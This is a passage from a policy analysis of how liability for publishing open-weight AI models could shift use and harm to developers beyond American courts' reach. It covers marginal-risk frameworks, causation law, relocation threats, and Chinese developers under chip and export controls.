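Continuing the example, suppose defenders would have used the withheld models to prevent 10 units of harm, and can still prevent half of that with substitutes. Suppose also that slower foreign releases prevent 4 units of harm.

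| Effect of liability | Calculation | Change in harm |
|---|---|---|
| Developers withhold models and users switch | −40 × (1 − 1.2) | +8 |
| Developers take more care and 60% of the gain leaks | −15 × (1 − 0.6) | −6 |
| Defenders lose tools and recover half of the benefit | 10 × (1 − 0.5) | +5 |
| Foreign releases slow down | −4 | −4 |
| Total | | +3 |

In this example, harm from reachable developers falls by 55, counting both the withheld models and the extra care. Harm from unreachable releases rises by 53: 48 from the withheld models plus 9 from leaked care, minus 4 for the slowdown. The overall leakage rate is therefore 96%, yet global harm increases because liability also removes defensive uses, and the leakage rate doesn't include that loss. When models have defensive uses, liability can therefore increase global harm even if the leakage rate is below 100%.

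The total is also sensitive to the estimates. If slower foreign releases prevented 10 units of harm instead of 4, liability would reduce total harm by 3 units. The effect of slower foreign releases may be the hardest number in the table to estimate, since it depends on how rivals react.

### Marginal risk

People who assess AI models rarely use the word "leakage", but many already compare a release with the available alternatives. This comparison is used to assess marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia, describes an early policy brief that recommended judging open models by their marginal risk relative to either closed models or older technologies.

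Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the recommendation into a procedure. An assessor first names a specific threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then establishes how much of this harm already happens without open models and how well existing defences cope with it. The assessor then looks for evidence that open models make the harm worse, asks how easily defenders could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this procedure and found six incomplete. They concluded that these six studies could not show by themselves that open models had increased the risk, but did not conclude that the studies were wrong.

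Their preliminary assessments differed by harm. They found a considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people, because open models let people with no skill make images that had long been possible with Photoshop. They thought the marginal risk from automated searches for software vulnerabilities was low, since attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the new ones too. That second assessment dates from February 2024 and needs redoing. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber abilities.

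The basic formula also gives a model's marginal risk. If withholding the model reduces global harm by H × (1 − dk), then publishing it adds the same amount to a world that already has the substitutes. In the first row of the first table, publishing adds 28 compared with that world, and the full 100 compared with a world that has no such models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls these the post-AI and pre-AI baselines, and its review of company policies found that developers are inconsistent about which one they use.

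Mixing them up can lead someone to subtract the effect of substitutes twice. Suppose a study reports a marginal risk of 28 units after allowing for substitutes. Someone who takes this figure for H and applies the 72% leakage rate again will conclude that withholding the model prevents only about 8 units of harm, rather than 28.

A post-AI baseline can also be out of date within weeks, because it normally includes only the models available on the day of the assessment. Leakage depends on what other developers publish later too. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* says it is unclear whether a company should count the systems it expects from competitors. An estimate of leakage has to include them, because the lead time depends on them.

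### How recent frameworks apply it

Tse and colleagues apply marginal risk to open weights in the most detail, comparing each release with existing tools and with closed models. A release that exceeds the best closed models gets the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring, while one well below them gets a simplified evaluation. This is a practical way to decide how much testing to do, but it could understate the marginal risk of a model that only equals a closed one, because a criminal whom the closed model's developer would detect and cut off does not have access to an equivalent. Tse and colleagues partly allow for this by saying that an ability should count as dangerous at a lower level in an open model than in a closed one. But Kapoor and colleagues caution that assessors should check how well the safeguards on closed models work before giving credit for them.

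Most other frameworks come from companies deciding about their own models. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to marginal risk relative to competitors. Under Meta's version, a model reached the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that model. One adequate substitute is therefore enough to bring a dangerous model below the threshold, even if the substitute is harder to use and would attract far fewer people.

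OpenAI's rule is more cautious. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says OpenAI may relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only after rigorously confirming the facts and judging that overall risk would not meaningfully increase. OpenAI must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains an argument similar to the claim that leakage can exceed 100%. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen. It does not estimate how likely or how large the effect would be, and it has an interest in the conclusion because it sells AI models.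 The policy requires more disclosure when Anthropic relies on the argument. If industry-wide risk is high and marginal risk is part of the case for going ahead, Anthropic must compare its models with competitors' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve.

### Small increases that add up

The most common objection to marginal risk, raised by Bengio and colleagues, is that small increases add up. If each release adds 5% to the harm that open-weight models cause, and assessors compare it only with the one before, no single release will look alarming. But after 20 releases, harm will be about 2.7 times its starting level. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in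 risk. It also calls it bad policy to judge open-weight releases only against earlier ones, since nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release.

Other dangerous industries avoid this problem by setting a fixed limit on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the American standard for aircraft as an example. Under that standard, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. A manufacturer cannot meet it by showing that its new plane is only slightly less safe than its last one.

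The objection is correct, and the best reply is to measure each release against two baselines. A fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, shows how much risk has built up, while a current baseline shows how much of that risk one decision can still change. The first *International AI Safety Report* recommends settling on a tolerable level of total risk before using marginal risk. It also notes that better defences can keep marginal risk low while models improve, so harm will not necessarily grow.

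A limit on total risk cannot replace the leakage calculation, however. If foreign releases have already pushed the total over the limit, somebody needs to act. But if nearly all the use of a withheld model would move to foreign models, withholding it will barely reduce the total, and the government would do better to look for a measure that leaks less.

The harm from a release should also include its effect as a substitute for later models. When a reachable developer publishes a model today, that release shortens the lead time of every similar model that another developer might withhold next year. A comparison with the previous release leaves this effect out. Liability applies to every model that developers publish while the law is in force, so a legislator should estimate its effect on the whole series of releases.

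### Pointing to other countries

The other objection is that every country can use the calculation as an excuse. Suppose developers in two countries are each about to publish equally dangerous models, and users will take whichever is available. The total harm is 100 units if either developer publishes and zero if neither does. Each government correctly calculates that if it alone imposed liability, leakage would be 100% and its law would achieve nothing. So neither imposes liability, and the world suffers 100 units of harm that the two countries could have prevented together.

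*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes the same trap for companies, each of which behaves recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to. The forum post *Marginal risk is BS* more bluntly calls marginal risk another excuse to keep building dangerous systems. A comment on the post imagines three developers, each with an independent risk of 80%. If these are risks of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one developer causes one is 99.2%. With only two developers, it is still 96%. Each developer can therefore say that it adds only 3.2 percentage points, and its contribution looks smaller the more dangerous its rivals are.

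The calculation estimates only what one country's law would change if other countries kept their laws the same. A government should also calculate what would happen if several countries acted together. In the example, a joint law would prevent 100 units of harm, although either country's law alone would prevent none. This is a strong argument for negotiating an agreement. Even a 10% chance that the second country will copy the first one's law means that the first country's law reduces expected harm by 10 units.

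To use this excuse honestly, a government would also need evidence that foreign models are as capable as the one its own developers would withhold, that they are no better protected, and that the people who cause harm would switch to them. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably establish even the first two points about their competitors, and they see a temptation for companies to overrate their own safeguards and underrate everyone else's. A government under pressure from its AI industry could easily make the same mistakes. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* raises a similar concern, that other companies will treat Anthropic's change of policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

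Finally, courts sometimes hold defendants liable even when someone else would have caused the harm anyway. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that protecting the worker at their mine would have made no difference, but some courts would still hold all five liable. A court could reasonably treat AI developers the same way, but a legislator could not infer from its decision about who should pay how much harm the law prevents.

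## How liability changes what a reachable developer does

The amount of leakage that liability causes depends first on whether reachable developers respond in a way that leaves a gap for others to fill. A developer's response depends on the damages it expects to pay and how much it gains from publishing.

### Expected liability

A developer can estimate its legal exposure with a simple product:

Expected liability = chance of harm × chance that a court holds the developer liable × damages

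Suppose a model has a 10% chance of causing $1 billion of harm, and a court would hold the developer liable in one in five such cases. The developer's expected liability is then $20 million, before legal costs. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that most viable tort claims settle before judgment, and that the threat of a long lawsuit alone can change a company's behaviour.

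The gain from publishing is harder to see because the developer gives the weights away. The developer may earn a good reputation, get free improvements from outside programmers and save the cost of running the model for its users. Ramakrishnan also mentions "commoditizing the complement", or giving one product away to increase demand for another. For example, a cloud company might publish a model to sell the computing power that runs it.

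In the hypothetical example below, any harm would cost $1 billion, and the gains are in millions of dollars.

| Response | Gain before damages | Chance of harm | Chance of liability under negligence | Net gain under negligence | Net gain under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 30 | 10% | 20% | 10 | −20 |
| Test and safeguard more, then publish | 25 | 6% | 10% | 19 | −5 |
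| Delay | 20 | 6% | 15% | 11 | −10 |
| Publish a weaker model | 12 | 2% | 15% | 9 | 2 |
| Offer hosted access only | 22 | 2% | 25% | 17 | 12 |
| Stop | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Under negligence, the developer does best by testing more and then publishing, because extra care makes both harm and a finding of fault less likely. The last column assumes that under strict liability victims win half the time, however careful the developer was. Publishing the full model then loses money even after extra testing, and hosted access becomes the best choice. A rule under which care doesn't improve a developer's chances in court can therefore push the developer into a response that leaves a gap.

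The way a developer releases a model also affects whether victims can prove their case. Ramakrishnan observes that a hosted service can log what its users do, while the victim of an attack made with downloaded weights will often struggle to show which model the attacker used. If courts held the developer liable for only one in fifty harms from published weights, publishing now would cost it $2 million in expected damages and leave a net gain of $28 million, the best result in the table, so liability would encourage the riskier kind of release. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability does not correct this but negligence partly does, because a court may find it careless to choose the riskier method without a good reason.

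AI Frontiers' opinion article *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues the opposite, that uncertain liability falls hardest on open developers, who have no control over their models after release, while closed developers can monitor use and comply more easily. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the harm. Investigators would work hard to find out which model someone used to attack a power grid, but van der Merwe and colleagues note that a person whose bank login is stolen may never learn that AI was involved. Liability for a catastrophe may therefore deter publication more than liability for everyday fraud, although a developer's limited assets weaken the deterrent for catastrophes too.

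### The possible responses

A developer that tests and safeguards more leaves the smallest gap, because users still get the model. It can remove dangerous material from the training data, or fine-tune the model as an attacker would to see what it can then do. But Ramakrishnan reports that research on tamper-resistant safeguards has not yet succeeded and that people may discover the best ways to draw out a model's abilities only after its release.

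Testing also creates legal risk. A record of dangerous results can help a victim prove causation and show that the developer knew of the danger, which may lead to punitive damages. A company that cares only about limiting its liability might therefore prefer not to test. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that fail to investigate harms or to hire independent evaluators. He doubts that this would be enough, however, and favours making such investigation a legal requirement.

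Delay leaves a gap only until the release, and the developer can use the time to let operators of critical infrastructure test the model and fix their systems. Delay may also reduce expected liability in a less useful way, because once a rival has published a similar model, a victim will find it harder to show that the later release made any difference. Each developer therefore has some incentive to let another release first.

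If the developer publishes a weaker model, it leaves a gap in the supply of the most capable open models. OpenAI published a weaker model in August 2025, when it released the open-weight GPT-OSS two days before its stronger closed model, GPT-5. AI Frontiers reports that OpenAI approved the release partly because GPT-OSS was behind the frontier. Hobbyists may be content with the weaker model, but anyone who needs the missing abilities has a reason to look elsewhere.

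Hosted access does not serve people who need to run the model privately, including hospitals with confidential records and criminals who want to avoid monitoring. It also carries some risk. Ramakrishnan cites a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Customers who fine-tune a hosted model can sometimes remove its safeguards, and thieves may steal the weights.

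The leakage calculation should include this remaining harm. Suppose publishing a model would cause 100 units of harm, offering it only as a hosted service would cause 20, and users who switch to unreachable releasers' models would cause 60 with those models. Harm from the reachable developer falls by 80 rather than 100, so the leakage rate is 75% (60/80) rather than 60%, and the net reduction is 20 units. Stopping the hosted service too would remove the remaining 20 units from the reachable developer, but more ordinary users would then have to switch.

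Liability has probably driven useful products off the market before. Ramakrishnan gives the example of vaccines, saying that American research and production revived after legislation shielded manufacturers. An AI developer has less reason to stop completely, because it can usually sell hosted access to a model even if liability deters it from publishing the weights.

Moving abroad could cause the most leakage, since the developer might publish the same weights with even less care, but it is also the hardest response to carry out.

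### Negligence and product liability for published weights

Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that publishes weights without properly testing whether the model encourages self-harm. A teenager downloads a copy, and the model induces them to self-harm. Negligence law applies even if the developer had no commercial motive, unless a court creates an exception on policy grounds. Product liability, which in some cases lets victims win without proving carelessness, covers only commercial distribution. It arguably applies if the developer published the weights for commercial advantage, and almost certainly doesn't otherwise. A large company that gives away a model to support its other products is therefore more exposed to liability than a volunteer group.

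American law has not settled whether software counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida ruled that a chatbot was a product. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives, is less promising for victims. Van der Merwe and colleagues say courts rarely add to the list of such activities and typically do not apply the rule to dangerous objects that have left the maker's control, as published weights have.

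The law professor Bryan Choi argues in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (2026) that someone who gives AI to the public still owes the ordinary duty of care. He says that any hope developers may have of being protected by their generosity relies on a discredited theory of charitable immunity. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, likewise rejects the argument that generative AI is lawful simply because it is open source. In *Tainted Source Code* (2025), Choi compares donated code with donated food and blood. Under judge-made law, the donor's charity did not affect liability, though legislatures later created limited protections. The comparison also suggests a compromise in which a legislature protects small donors who meet basic safety standards.

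Courts judge whether a developer took enough care partly by what the industry does. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) adds that American courts ask which practices are reasonable, not merely which are common, so voluntary standards such as the US government's AI Risk Management Framework may already carry legal weight.

Leakage depends heavily on whether a court can find the decision to publish negligent in itself. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, argues that negligence covers only missing precautions, not the decision to carry on a dangerous activity carefully. Ramakrishnan disagrees, citing a Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. If Weil is right, negligence will mostly make developers take more care, which leaves little room for leakage. If Ramakrishnan is right,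 it may also stop some releases. Ramakrishnan's reading seems the better guide to what a cautious company lawyer would advise.

Developers also cannot be sure whether they would be liable when criminals misuse their models. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts usually excuse a defendant if the misuse was unforeseeable, which is hard to argue for companies that publicly warn of such misuse. But courts have also protected gun manufacturers from liability for foreseeable misuse, and states disagree about when to do so.

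### When the attacker could have used another model

A release is a "but-for" cause of an injury if the injury would not have happened without it. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a criminal who uses an AI system to make a destructive computer worm, and they stipulate that the criminal could not have made it without the system. Suppose that an equally capable Chinese model was also available to download. The developer can argue that, if it had withheld its own model, the criminal would have used the Chinese one and the victims would have suffered the same loss. If that is true, the release was not a but-for cause.

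A civil plaintiff normally has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the loss. The table applies this rule to a $100 million loss, assuming the plaintiff can prove everything else. It also shows an alternative in which damages are proportional to the chance that the release caused the loss.

| Chance the attacker would have done the same harm with another model | Expected harm that withholding prevents | Damages under the usual rule | Proportional damages |
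|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $90 million | $100 million | $90 million |
| 40% | $60 million | $100 million | $60 million |
| 60% | $40 million | $0 | $40 million |
| 95% | $5 million | $0 | $5 million |

In this simple case, the first column is also the leakage rate. Under the usual rule, damages fall to zero once leakage exceeds 50%, so liability stops discouraging publication where withholding the model would prevent the least harm. The developer has an even stronger defence if the substitute would have done more harm. The but-for test therefore limits leakage, although nobody designed it to. Proportional damages would match the developer's incentives more closely to the harm that withholding prevents.

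The brake is imperfect because a developer has to decide before it knows what rivals will publish, while a court looks at what was available on the day of the attack. If the model was six months ahead of its rivals, an attacker in the second month after release would have no close substitute for it, but an attacker in the tenth month may have several. The court should ignore substitutes built from the released weights, since they would not have existed without the release. If a substitute would have allowed only a smaller attack, the release is still a but-for cause of the extra damage.

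The developer's defence is weaker for accidents than for harm caused by determined criminals, who would have looked for a replacement. A teenager harmed by a chatbot might well have tried another one, but that chatbot would not necessarily have behaved the same way.

Courts might also decline to apply the test strictly. A victim could argue that the attack used this developer's model, whatever else was available, just as an arsonist cannot escape liability by showing that a second arsonist was waiting nearby. But the developer is more like someone who supplied the arsonist's matches than like the arsonist. Asbestos litigation is also a weaker precedent than it seems, because workers had typically breathed in several companies' asbestos, while the unused Chinese model contributed nothing to the attack.

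Victims may have a better chance of persuading a court to relax the burden of proof. Ramakrishnan shows that courts often do this when the ordinary rules would leave a class of deserving plaintiffs without a remedy. In *Zuchowicz*, a federal appeals court ruled that if carelessness makes a kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the carelessness caused it. In *Gardner*, a sailor had last been seen more than five hours before anyone noticed he was missing, and the ship's captain did not try to rescue him. The court required full damages even though nobody could show that a search would have saved him.

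These rulings help most when the evidence is unclear, as it often will be. Police may never catch the attacker or learn which other models the attacker could have used. A court could also make the developer prove that the attacker would have succeeded without its model. If nobody knows which model the attacker used, victims might ask for market-share liability, under which each company pays according to its share of the market. Courts developed this rule for women who could not identify the manufacturer of the pregnancy drug that harmed them. But some of the largest shares of the open-weight market may belong to developers who would never pay.

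A looser causation test would compensate more victims, but it would also renew the pressure to withhold models that have close substitutes. Under a strict test, if several developers publish equally dangerous models, each can argue that the others' models would have enabled the same harm, and no victim recovers damages from any of them. A legislature could reduce both problems by relaxing the test when a developer skipped affordable precautions and keeping it strict when the only complaint is that the developer published the model.

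### A formal model of the release decision

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* analyses a penalty that developers pay when their models are not open enough, so it works in the opposite direction from liability. The developer chooses a level of openness from 0 (no release) to 1 (everything public). Another firm can then improve the model for a specialised use, and the two share the revenue. Greater openness makes improvement cheaper and moves hosting costs to the other firm. The developer loses income from access fees but gains a reputational benefit.

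For a developer choosing between a fully closed model and one that just meets the required openness, the break-even penalty is:

Penalty = required openness × (revenue given up + cost of opening − reputational benefit − hosting costs saved)

The amounts in brackets are for a fully open model. Suppose they are 50, 80, 15 and 5, and the regulator requires an openness of 0.5. The developer opens the model only if the penalty exceeds 0.5 × 110, or 55. If the penalty is smaller, the developer keeps the model closed and pays it. If the penalty and the required openness are both very high, the developer does not release the model at all.

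The developer's choice also depends on the model's baseline performance. A developer with a strong model usually prefers to keep it closed, because it can charge for access without anyone else's help. A developer with a weak model may partially open it so that another firm will improve it.

Liability for publishing would add a cost to opening a model rather than to keeping it closed. It would not change the decision of the developer in the example, which already loses 55 by opening its model. It matters only to developers that would otherwise have published, and the theory suggests that many of them have models behind the frontier. Those models are also the most likely to have close substitutes, so leakage would probably be higher if their developers withheld them.

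That inference goes beyond what the theory was built to show. The theory leaves out rival developers and harm to third parties, and it assumes particular cost functions. The paper lists competition between several developers as a subject for future work.

### Whether developers would leave

The best-known recent prediction that liability would make people leave concerned California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the largest AI models. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, welcomed the bill's duty of reasonable care as a step toward holding the people who build AI systems responsible. In August, OpenAI warned that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that leaving would not help, because the bill covered any developer doing business in the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill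 in September, so the prediction was never tested.

California passed a narrower law, SB 53, in 2025, and New York followed with its RAISE Act. Both require large developers to adopt safety protocols. OpenAI and Anthropic stayed in San Francisco, but this is weak evidence about how developers respond to liability, because neither law gives injured people a new right to sue for damages. A move to Texas would not have caused much leakage, since American courts could still reach the company.

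Leaving the United States would be much harder. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the president could stop a leading developer without asking Congress. Export controls already cover advanced chips, and emergency economic powers would let the government freeze assets and block transactions with foreigners. A leading developer would need to move millions of chips, far more than the few thousand that smugglers usually move at a time. A company that abandoned its chips would still need American suppliers, investors and banks, or foreign banks that do business in America.

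This is a forecast about what a president would do, but the practical obstacles are convincing. They apply much less to a small team that fine-tunes existing models, because it could move with a few laptops and rent computing power abroad. A foreign developer could also still hire engineers who leave on their own. Redwood Research therefore gives a good reason to discount the largest companies' threats to relocate, but a weaker reason to dismiss relocation altogether.

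In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues against the wider claim that regulation drives AI development away. According to Abiri, OpenAI warned the American government that "regulatory arbitrage" would move development to places with little oversight. Abiri replies that China, the rival in most such warnings, has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, and that Baidu's chatbot waited roughly six months for a security assessment. In Britain, financial companies that tested products under a regulator's supervision received authorisation 40% faster than usual. Abiri also cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's technology gap mainly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules and restrictive immigration and labour policies.

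Most of this evidence comes from other industries, and firms that volunteer for a supervised trial may be unusually promising. The evidence also concerns clear rules, whereas in a negligence suit, a jury decides years later what the developer should have done. Abiri writes that "uncertain liability creates paralysis", which suggests that lawsuits could discourage releases even if well-designed regulation does not.

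Companies have made such threats before. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in May 2023 that the company might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Within days, he said it had no plans to leave.

### Cases in which legal risk changed a release

In the clearest documented case, Meta said in July 2024 that it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the European Union because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment. When it published the weights of the Llama 3.2 vision models that September, it did not license them to people or companies based in the EU. Legal uncertainty therefore changed the terms of an open-weight release, though Meta's concern was regulation rather than liability to victims.

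Meta's response would protect a developer less well from tort claims. A developer can use its licence to bar Europeans from using a model, but a criminal elsewhere can ignore the licence and use the model to injure someone in Europe. To avoid such claims, the developer would have to withhold the weights from everyone.

Other examples are mostly assertions. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration for protection from state AI laws, and Fortune (2025) quoted its argument that "overly burdensome" laws would benefit China. OpenAI had an obvious interest in that conclusion and did not identify a release the laws had stopped. AI Frontiers says that expanded liability discourages open development, and notes that Meta delayed its largest open model and suggested it might keep future ones closed. But Meta publicly cited "novel safety concerns", not lawsuits.

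Neither company's account is conclusive, since businesses rarely publish their lawyers' advice and may prefer to talk about safety. None of these examples shows a developer withholding weights for fear of paying damages. But strong liability for published weights barely exists yet, so one would expect few such cases even if a future law would have a large effect.

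## Who releases models in its place

If liability leads an American developer to withhold a model, developers beyond the law's reach might release more than they had planned, less, or the same. Leakage depends partly on their response, because users can switch only to a model that someone has released.

### How rivals might respond

Developers who give weights away usually hope to win users, and more users are available when a free model that would have been popular is never released. A rival might then replace it by releasing its own model earlier than planned, or by giving away a model it had meant to sell.

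A rival might instead release models for its own reasons, regardless of the withdrawal. Leakage can still occur, because people can switch to models the rival would have released anyway, but the withdrawal does not add to the supply.

The rival could also publish less. It may have planned to build on the withheld weights, and would now have to train a model from scratch or find another one to start from. Weaker competition could have the same effect. A developer can't charge much for a model while an equally good one is free, so it gives up little revenue by publishing its own. Without that free model, the rival might be able to make money by keeping its weights private.

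In the hypothetical example below, the withheld model would have caused 10 units of harm a month for 24 months, or 240 in total, and its users would have stayed with it throughout. A foreign substitute causes 8 units a month once it appears. The rows differ only in when the substitute arrives.

| What the rival does | Substitute arrives after | Harm from the substitute | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
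| Brings its release forward | 3 months | 168 | 70% |
| Does not react | 6 months | 144 | 60% |
| Has to do without the withheld weights | 12 months | 96 | 40% |

Leakage also depends on whether American courts can hold the rival developer liable. If users switch to a French company with American customers and property, a court may be able to make that company pay damages, and its releases do not count as leakage. Chinese developers matter most because they publish the strongest open-weight models and are mostly beyond the reach of American courts.

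### Why Chinese developers publish weights

Free weights help Chinese companies win customers who would not send confidential data to servers in China. A bank in Frankfurt, for example, can download a model and run it on its own machines. Releasing weights also advertises the developer's paid service. When Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026, it charged overseas users $2 per million input tokens (words or parts of words) and promised to publish the weights the following week, according to *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times. Few customers could run the model themselves, because it has 2.4 trillion parameters, and even a version compressed to half a byte per parameter would fill fifteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Most people who want the full model will pay a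 company to host it, which may well be Alibaba.

The Chinese government also wants these models to spread. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint investigation of Chinese open-weight models. They report that China's cabinet, the State Council, ordered the creation of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They also report that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power help the leading developers survive heavy losses. The committees see this as a plan to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution fellow who testified to the Select Committee in April, describes a more modest goal of putting AI to use rather than building artificial general intelligence, and free models would serve that goal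 too.

None of these motives depends on whether an American developer publishes its next model. An American withdrawal would make publishing somewhat more rewarding, but the committees found that the United States already lacks an open-weight alternative that can compete on price and performance. Chinese developers already face little competition, so losing one more American competitor should change their plans very little. The middle row of the table seems most accurate for now, though nobody has been able to test it.

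### Chips and revenue

American export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese developers can buy. Many developers got round the limit by renting chips in data centres outside China. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to circumvent existing restrictions, according to the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls (BIS, 2026).

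According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a data centre now needs a licence to use advanced chips if it provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because someone there might divert them, but it exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters.

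Chinese developers may find other chips, but if the rule delays their releases, it will also make liability more effective. In the example above, leakage falls from 60% to 40% if the substitute takes 12 months to arrive instead of 6.

A shortage of chips could also encourage developers to release their weights, because they don't need chips to serve users who run the models on their own hardware. An analysis in Lawfare, a website on national security law, argues that tighter chip controls make Chinese firms more dependent on state resources and therefore more willing to follow the state's priorities. That argument is about how firms acquire capabilities, but open release is also a state priority. Chip controls may therefore weaken the models Chinese developers train without making the developers less keen to release them.

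The need for revenue pushes developers toward closing their models. According to the House committees, some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. That would affect a company such as Airbnb, but a criminal would ignore it. Stan (2026) reported on November 16, in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, that Alibaba had gone further and kept the weights of its new flagship private, unlike those of earlier Qwen flagships. The formal model of openness discussed earlier would predict this, since a developer with a strong model can charge for it without outside help. Alibaba does not seem to be using its position to raise prices yet. It charges $1.50 per million input tokens for Qwen4-Max, less than the overseas launch price of Qwen3.8-Max.

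### Beijing's controls

The Chinese government could do more to limit leakage than any American court. In July 2026, officials and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI discussed restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, describes a government that wants to spread open models around the world but worries about what advanced ones can do. The American government had a similar worry in June, when it briefly restricted exports of Anthropic's latest products because of their hacking ability.

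On October 16, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, sets out the thresholds for large models, as described by a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. They are:

- training that used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations,
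- more than 2 trillion parameters, or
- capability among the top ten in the world.

The draft would also ban exports of any model trained on "core data", a legal category for data that the state considers vital to national security or the economy.

These thresholds would cover the best Chinese models, but the draft is lenient toward open release. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, quote the commerce ministry as saying that companies could open-source AI technology under automatic licences, almost as soon as they file the paperwork. Technology that is already public would be exempt. According to the account that Stan quotes, DeepSeek and MiniMax have both registered and obtained the right to publish and license their models abroad.

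The Chinese developer Moonshot's latest release also suggests that the controls are not stopping publication. By late November, Moonshot had published the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) calls the largest open-source model in the world. If Alibaba published Qwen3.8-Max as planned, Kimi K3.1 Pro must have more than 2.4 trillion parameters, well above the draft threshold.

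The draft does give companies a mild reason to keep weights private, because it does not count online access as an export. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) lists services reached through websites, apps and programming interfaces among the exclusions. A company that sells only hosted access therefore has nothing to register. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, so the rules may have influenced the decision to keep it closed, but the money Alibaba can earn from it is enough to explain that decision.

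Officials learn from registration what companies want to publish, and they could later make today's automatic licences discretionary. Even then, the controls would probably delay releases more often than prevent them. A model that ranks among the top ten this year may not next year, and the ministry promises to take technologies off the list as they become outdated, according to ifeng's transcript of its answers to reporters, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

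The draft treats hacking tools more strictly. It would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict AI-assisted searches for software vulnerabilities. The effect on leakage depends largely on whether officials would apply these rules to general-purpose models that are good at hacking. In September, an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, known abroad as Z.AI, could by itself build complete exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. According to the House committees, the developer considered the model comparable at this to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. If Beijing stopped the publication of models like Zhipu's, much less of the risk from cyberattacks would leak abroad under American liability.

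Comments on the draft closed on November 15, and exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies until the final rules take effect. In early December 2026, Chinese developers were still publishing very large models, but one of the most important had stopped publishing its best ones. Over the next year, foreign substitutes for an ordinary American open-weight model will probably be plentiful, but substitutes for an exceptional one are much less certain.

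### Building on American weights

Withholding weights slows a foreign developer only if it would have used them and cannot get the same help elsewhere. Three years ago, the effect might have been large. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* recounts that many Chinese laboratories first built their models on Meta's Llama and its architecture. As late as January 2025, DeepSeek used Llama as the base for two of the smaller models it published alongside R1. It trained them on about 800,000 examples prepared with its own models, which made them better than the Llama originals.

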